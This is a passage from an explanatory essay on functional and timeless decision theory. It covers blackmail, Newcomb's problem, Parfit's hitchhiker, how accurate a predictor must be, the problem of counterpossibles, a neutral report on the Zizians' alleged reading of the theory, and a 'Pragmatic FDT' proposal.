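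He also makes the more technical objection that, in Blackmail, FDT judges an act by looking only at situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. This is true only if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, since a refuser then never gets a letter. A fallible blackmailer sometimes sends her one, and she does refuse. The whole expected loss from refusing comes from those cases, which is why an FDT agent pays when the blackmailer's error rate is high.

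### Pride as an alternative to FDT

Schwarz thinks a better way to design an agent who resists blackmail is to change what the agent wants. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than pay her, CDT would recommend refusing. She could foresee this and would leave him alone. Schwarz says CDT agents with a vengeful streak rarely face blackmail, and suggests that evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason.

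James objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. If we can repair any bad recommendation by giving the agent different desires, he argued, we lose the standard for comparing decision theories. But Schwarz offers his proposal as a way to build a successful agent, not as a defence of CDT's advice to people who lack Donald's pride.

Pride is also much closer than FDT to a rule of never giving in. Suppose paying any blackmailer would humiliate Donald so badly that he would give up $2,000,000 to avoid it. He will refuse both the perfect predictor and a man who threatens everyone, even though refusing that man can't deter him and will cost Donald $1,000,000. Fiona, who has no such feelings about paying, refuses the predictor but pays the man who threatens everyone. FDT by itself therefore won't produce an agent that never yields; that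 depends on the agent's values.

### The Zizians

Some people think the Zizians, a small group that split from the rationalist community around LessWrong and took their name from Ziz LaSota, read FDT as a command to resist coercion at any cost. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes LaSota as the alleged leader of a cultlike group linked to six deaths, and reports that she will represent herself in a federal gun case. In Vermont, another alleged member faces a possible death sentence over the fatal shooting of a Border Patrol agent in January 2025. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports that the defendant's lawyer was still asking prosecutors to share evidence 18 months later. The courts have yet to decide these charges.

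The link to functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Mojave, a critic of the group. Mojave begins the account of the group's philosophy in *The Zizians* with FDT and claims that members stretched the theory into a rule of never surrendering. This is an outsider's inference about why they acted as they did.

LaSota's words, as quoted in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* (Byron, 2025), don't establish it. In a metaphor about vampires seizing the state, LaSota wrote that there would be "no moral obligation not to perform self defense" against a vampire who used the state for violence. She also wrote that unusually many people would avenge her if somebody killed or unjustly imprisoned her. The first remark is about the ethics of self-defence. The second sounds like an attempt at deterrence, but people made such threats long before FDT existed. Byron's article doesn't mention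 decision theory.

If anyone did read the theory this way, they left out the most important part of the calculation. Police officers with a warrant will usually arrest someone whether or not they expect her to resist. So Fiona's resistance would prevent few arrests, and she would have to weigh that small benefit against the injuries and extra years in prison it was likely to bring her.

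## Do the theories need source code or exact copies?

Neither timeless decision theory (TDT) nor functional decision theory (FDT) requires source code or an exact copy of the agent. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver can judge the agent only by her face and voice, and FDT still tells her to pay him. Many readers assume that the theories apply only to computer programs or to people who have been scanned and duplicated, which would make them useless to ordinary people, whose code nobody can read.

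This assumption runs together three claims:

- The predictor must read the agent's code.
- The agent must read the predictor's code.
- The agent must know her own code.

All three are false, though it is easy to find examples in the literature where they hold.

### Idealized examples

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can access its own source code, S, and a string of symbols, X, that records everything it remembers and perceives. Dai treats the physical world as another program, which runs S as a subroutine. Choosing S's output for X therefore determines what happens wherever the world-program runs S on X.

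Dai illustrates this with a short program for counterfactual mugging. A being called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. In Dai's program, Omega's prediction is a function that takes S as an input, and the AI examines that function to judge its accuracy. All three claims are true of this example.

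Yudkowsky's main example in the TDT paper is just as idealized. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy him and his surroundings. They run the copy until it picks one box or two, fill or empty box B to match, and let Andy choose at 8 a.m. The prediction can't be wrong unless a cosmic ray strikes a transistor. Yudkowsky says that exact copies make the principles clearer, and he relaxes the assumption a few pages later.

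Game theorists have also studied players that read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can inspect the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two such programs that differ by one irrelevant line would defect against each other, so later researchers designed programs that can cooperate despite such differences. All these programs depend on reading the opponent's code, but the psychological twins in the FDT paper sit in separate rooms and neither reads the other's code. FDT tells them to cooperate because they reason alike.

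### Predicting without a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor need not run the agent's decision function himself, and may have only a mental model of her or some notes.

Yudkowsky explains how a prediction can be accurate without a copy of the agent. In a famous story, a teacher told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, which gave him the answer, 5,050, without the long addition. A predictor may find a similar shortcut to the agent's decision.

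The predictor can also leave out details that don't affect the choice. Suppose Andy will choose in a room with green walls. The predictor simulates him in a million rooms with walls of every colour except green, and 999 out of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box. None of them is in exactly Andy's situation, but the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will take one box too, provided Andy doesn't know that green is special. If trivial details could change Andy's choice, the simulations might split 70 to 30, and the predictor would be less sure.

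Yudkowsky doubts that tiny disturbances determine most people's choices in Newcomb's problem, since people have strong opinions about it. He would be sceptical, but open to persuasion, if he heard that someone alive today could predict a stranger's choice with 90% accuracy after talking to her for an hour.

Dai also allows for rough matches. S's output can matter through a different subroutine that always gives the same results, one that agrees with S only on some inputs, or one that returns only the first bit (a single 0 or 1) of S's output. A predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only one bit, since the choice is between one box and two.

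If the predictor's shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's reasoning, TDT can use a single node in the agent's graph to represent both. If the answers only probably match, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability. The arrow points that way because a change in the agent's reasoning would lead the predictor to change its model of the agent, but a change in the model would not change the agent.

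He adds that mathematicians already use methods that are only probably right. A well-known test for prime numbers lets a composite number through at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that a composite number passes ten independent rounds is less than one in a million. But he calls his treatment of fallible predictors "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

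### What the agent has to know

An agent can follow FDT without understanding how the predictor works. In Newcomb's problem, she knows the predictor's record and that he has studied her, and Yudkowsky says the predictor's methods may be beyond human comprehension.

Reading the predictor's code could even hurt her. If she can run his program and see the forecast before she chooses, she may treat it as settled and take both boxes. A predictor who works this out will leave box B empty. Demski, replying to MacAskill, says that simple formal models of theories like FDT do fail in problems where the agent can simulate the predictor.

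An FDT agent doesn't need to know her own source code. FDT's formula requires a variable for her decision function's output, but she doesn't have to know the output's value. In the smoking lesion problem, Fiona works out what to do even though she can't tell which of two decision functions she is running. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no real agent could do the full calculation with all her beliefs and every possible action, but they expect agents who approximate FDT to have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of ideal FDT agents.

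Two of their examples are closer to ordinary life. In one, ten people decide separately whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten do. If they all know that everyone follows causal decision theory (CDT), nobody votes unless they already expect the others to. People who follow FDT vote, because each recognizes that the others are reasoning about the question in the same way.

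In the other example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which would take a few dozen gym visits, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. Carl, the CDT agent, skips today's visit because going today won't make him go in future. Fiona goes because she will face much the same decision next week and expects to decide it the same way. Neither example involves code, but both require the decisions to be alike in every way that matters, which is a lot to assume about ten strangers, or about oneself from one week to the next.

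### The driver in the desert

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose he is equally good at recognizing honest promises. Paying him costs $1,000, and being left in the desert costs the equivalent of $1,000,000. Fiona compares two outputs for the situation in which she has arrived in the city:

- **Pay:** he probably believes her, but there is a 1% chance that he takes her for a liar and drives off. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
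- **Don't pay:** he probably sees through her, but there is a 1% chance that she gets a free ride. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

She therefore pays.

The driver doesn't need to model the agent's decision-making. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she is clever enough to know what she would do in the city, so she can't sincerely promise to pay unless she would. In effect, she predicts her own choice, and the driver reads that prediction in her face. Her prediction and her later decision both depend on how she reasons about paying.

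The link would be weaker if she knew herself less well. A driver who detects only conscious lies will rescue someone who sincerely expects to pay and then changes her mind. So the agent needs some self-knowledge, but only the kind people rely on whenever they make a promise.

The driver could also be a much worse judge of character. If he is right equally often about honest promises and lies, Fiona should pay as long as his accuracy is above about 50.03%. If he never doubts an honest promise, she should pay as long as he catches more than one lie in a thousand, because a liar's expected loss is then more than $1,000.

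### How accurate a predictor must be

The break-even point in Newcomb's problem is almost as low. Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. If his accuracy comes from modelling her decision, the calculation works the same way as in the twins' dilemma. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better when q is above 50.05%.

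| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is low only because the million is much larger than the $1,000. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, with $2,000 in the predictor's box and $1,000 in the other, the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time.

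A more general form of the calculation shows why the source of the accuracy matters. Let a be the chance that box B is full in the hypothetical where Fiona's decision function returns one-boxing, and b the chance that it is full in the hypothetical where the function returns two-boxing. One-boxing is better when

(a − b) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

So a must exceed b by more than 0.1 percentage points. A predictor can have an excellent record even when a and b are equal. For example, if 90% of people take one box and he fills the box for everybody, he is right 90% of the time. But his forecasts don't depend on anyone's decision, so Fiona should take both boxes.

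### Forecasts that don't depend on the decision

Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who checks only whether the agent had a professor who took both boxes. This predictor might often be right, since students pick up their teachers' opinions. But nothing the agent decides now affects what her professor did, and the professor wasn't predicting her. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor checks for a gene.

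This predictor wouldn't stay accurate among people who follow FDT and know his method. They would all take both boxes, so he would be wrong about everyone whose professor took one box, and those people would leave with $1,001,000 each.

MacAskill turns such cases into an objection. The predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The predictor might know how she has acted before, or might have painted the box with the $1,000 in her favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like these, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet a large part of the case for FDT is the appeal of one-boxing, which he says never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

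Demski replies that when the predictor's methods are this crude, it isn't clear that we should want to take one box. He adds that a forecast based on nationality might depend slightly on the agent's decision, because some of her compatriots may reason as she does due to a common cause, such as a fairy tale they all read as children.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor fills the box for every Scot if most Scots take one box. Fiona is Scottish, and 10% of Scots, including her, decide the same way. Another 45% always take one box, and the remaining 45% always take two. If her function returns one-boxing, 55% of Scots take one box and her box is full. If it returns two-boxing, only 45% do and her box is empty, so she should take one box. But if 60% of Scots always took one box and 30% always took two, her box would be full either way and she should take both.

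MacAskill's example of past behaviour is also ambiguous. If Fiona made her earlier choices with the same decision function in similar situations, a forecast based on them depends on that function, much as her future gym visits do. She can ignore the forecast only if she made her earlier choices in some other way.

She will often know a predictor's record but not his method. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, and she thinks there is a probability m that he models her reasoning and otherwise relies on something like a gene. The difference between a and b is then 0.98 × m, so with these sums one-boxing is better when m is above about 0.1%. She should therefore take one box unless she is almost certain that his forecast merely correlates with her choice. This makes MacAskill's objection less important in practice, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the method shouldn't matter at all.

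He also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly even though there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere correlation. If a physical process that correlates with one-boxing were made more like a predictor in tiny steps, FDT's recommendation would switch at some step from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such switching points, because a tiny change in value can make one option better than another.

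That is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the difference between a and b would then grow gradually, and the two options would be almost equally good at the switching point. But if a process either contains the agent's decision function or doesn't, a tiny physical change could alter the expected payoff by hundreds of thousands of dollars. FDT's defenders therefore need an account of partial dependence.

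### How would the prediction have been different?

If the predictor is an exact copy of the agent, she knows what to suppose about its output when she supposes that her own is different. For any other predictor, she needs a source for the values of a and b.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that "FDT falls silent" unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. He says the predictor's algorithm will hardly ever be the same as the agent's, so FDT needs a fact about what the predictor would have forecast if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. But if her algorithm in fact returns one-boxing, it is impossible for it to return two-boxing, and he thinks there is no fact about what would follow from this counterpossible. He also argues that FDT would become updateless evidential decision theory if it relied instead on what the agent would expect on learning her function's output.

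MacAskill thinks that taking the supposition seriously has absurd consequences. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the rest of mathematics would have to be different too, and so would the laws of physics that rely on it. Such a world might have no atoms and nothing of value, and an agent in front of two boxes shouldn't be imagining it. He calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" because it lacks a theory of these suppositions.

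For Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent changes one variable in her model, along with whatever depends on it in her graph. She doesn't have to imagine a whole world with different arithmetic, only to answer narrow questions such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people already handle such questions fairly well, because they notice when someone is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction.

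They also point out that mathematicians can reason sensibly about statements that may turn out to be impossible. In the 1980s, for example, mathematicians showed that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be a very peculiar elliptic curve, and this result later became a step in the theorem's proof. The comparison is imperfect because those mathematicians didn't yet know that they were supposing something impossible, while Fiona has to imagine taking two boxes even though she is nearly certain that she will take one. Yudkowsky answers in the TDT paper that an agent doesn't know her decision as a logical fact as long as further thought could still change it.

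None of this explains how to find the dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of an account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Demski replies that CDT also needs a graph, which somebody has to supply. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Judea Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for the other dependencies in Fiona's graph.

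Demski thinks no decision theory can avoid the difficulty, because physics is itself mathematical, so imagining a different act ultimately means imagining different mathematics. He says the difficulty would look damning if some other theory could avoid it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that causal decision theory can. On his view, a causal decision theorist who imagines a different act need not hold the initial state of the universe fixed, so she can imagine a slightly different past that leads to that act without contradiction.

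The charge that FDT gives no answer is too strong for Newcomb's problem as people usually describe it. In that description, the predictor reliably works out what the agent will decide, which is enough to draw the arrow. The agent doesn't need exact values for a and b, as long as she can tell that they differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. In Bentham's Bulldog's version with $2,000 and $1,000, a and b have to differ by more than 50 percentage points, and a rough judgement may not be enough. A person deciding whether to trust a sibling in a prisoner's dilemma with similar sums would get little help from the formula.

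### Two calculators with opposite signs

Even exact simulation may be a less clear case than it seems. MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. Given 6288 + 1048, the first displays 7336 and the second −7336.

The second calculator is computing the negative of the sum if the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, and the same sum in a different notation if they use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the calculator is running. By the same reasoning, there would be no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and so no fact about what FDT recommends.

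One answer is that FDT doesn't need the two algorithms to be the same. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different, however the foreigners read theirs. Similarly, suppose a predictor's simulation prints a minus sign when it takes one box. The important question is whether the predictor puts the million in the box when he sees the minus sign. That is an ordinary physical fact, and it doesn't depend on whether we call the output "one-boxing" or "minus one-boxing".

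MacAskill also raises a harder problem. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if its states can be matched to the algorithm's states, and with enough ingenuity almost any system can be matched to almost any algorithm. If some part of the US economy happened to match Fiona's decision function, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must not have this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

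A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested an answer from the philosopher David Chalmers. On Chalmers's account, a system runs a computation only if its parts are arranged so that it would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received other inputs. Someone could match the ripples on a pond to a calculator's steps for one sum after the fact, but the ripples wouldn't have matched if the sum had been different. The reader adds that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

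This rules out most accidental matches, though one system can still run many computations at once. But Chalmers's account doesn't supply everything FDT needs. It concerns a system's internal steps, so Gauss's shortcut and the long addition would normally count as different computations. FDT has to connect them, because predictors usually take shortcuts. The account also leaves open how much a process that merely resembles Fiona's reasoning would change if her output were different.

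Bentham's Bulldog also asks what you should do if someone who was psychologically identical to you until a prisoner's dilemma began then defects. If you should defect in reply, you are both running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. But if you cooperate, you aren't running the same algorithm, so you should defect. A defender can answer that what the two of you compute depends on how you were before the choice, not on whether your answers match. If you were identical, you will give the same answer unless chance plays a part, in which case the other person's defection is like an error from a calculator hit by a cosmic ray.

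### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, which appeared in July 2026, is an attempt to do without a theory of counterpossibles or a definition of when two algorithms are the same. An agent who follows it goes through four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs.
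3. For each match, she finds the response that would pay best if the other process responded in the corresponding way. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. If the best of these responses beats the CDT option, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The foreign calculator matches the ordinary one once the agent adds or removes the minus signs. A match can also be partial, since two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike only to a low offer. A match with the US economy would count only if the agent could find it and profit from it, and nobody has shown how she could. A gene doesn't match her decision because it doesn't change with it, so she takes both boxes when the predictor checks for a gene.

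The agent can find matches with the methods people already use to check whether two programs do the same job. She can compare their code if she has it, or give both the same inputs and look for cases where the outputs differ. She can also test a predictor with a randomized trial, for example by teaching a random half of his subjects an argument for taking one box before he studies them. He should predict more one-boxing in that half if he models their reasoning, but his forecasts won't change if he only checks a gene.

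This is a sensible way to estimate the probability m in the earlier calculation, and it answers the complaint that FDT gives no advice without an exact copy. But two agents in the same situation may get different advice because one is better at finding matches. The method also fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option, as its author concedes. And in the third step, the agent must still suppose that the matching process responds in a way it won't. The proposal gives her a rule for making that supposition but doesn't explain why the rule is correct.

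Its advice about human predictors also seems wrong. The author thinks the agent should usually take both boxes when the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will one-box, because instinct is so limited. But with the usual sums, if that instinct makes box B even one percentage point more likely to be full for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer, one-boxing adds $10,000 to the agent's expected payoff and costs the agent $1,000.
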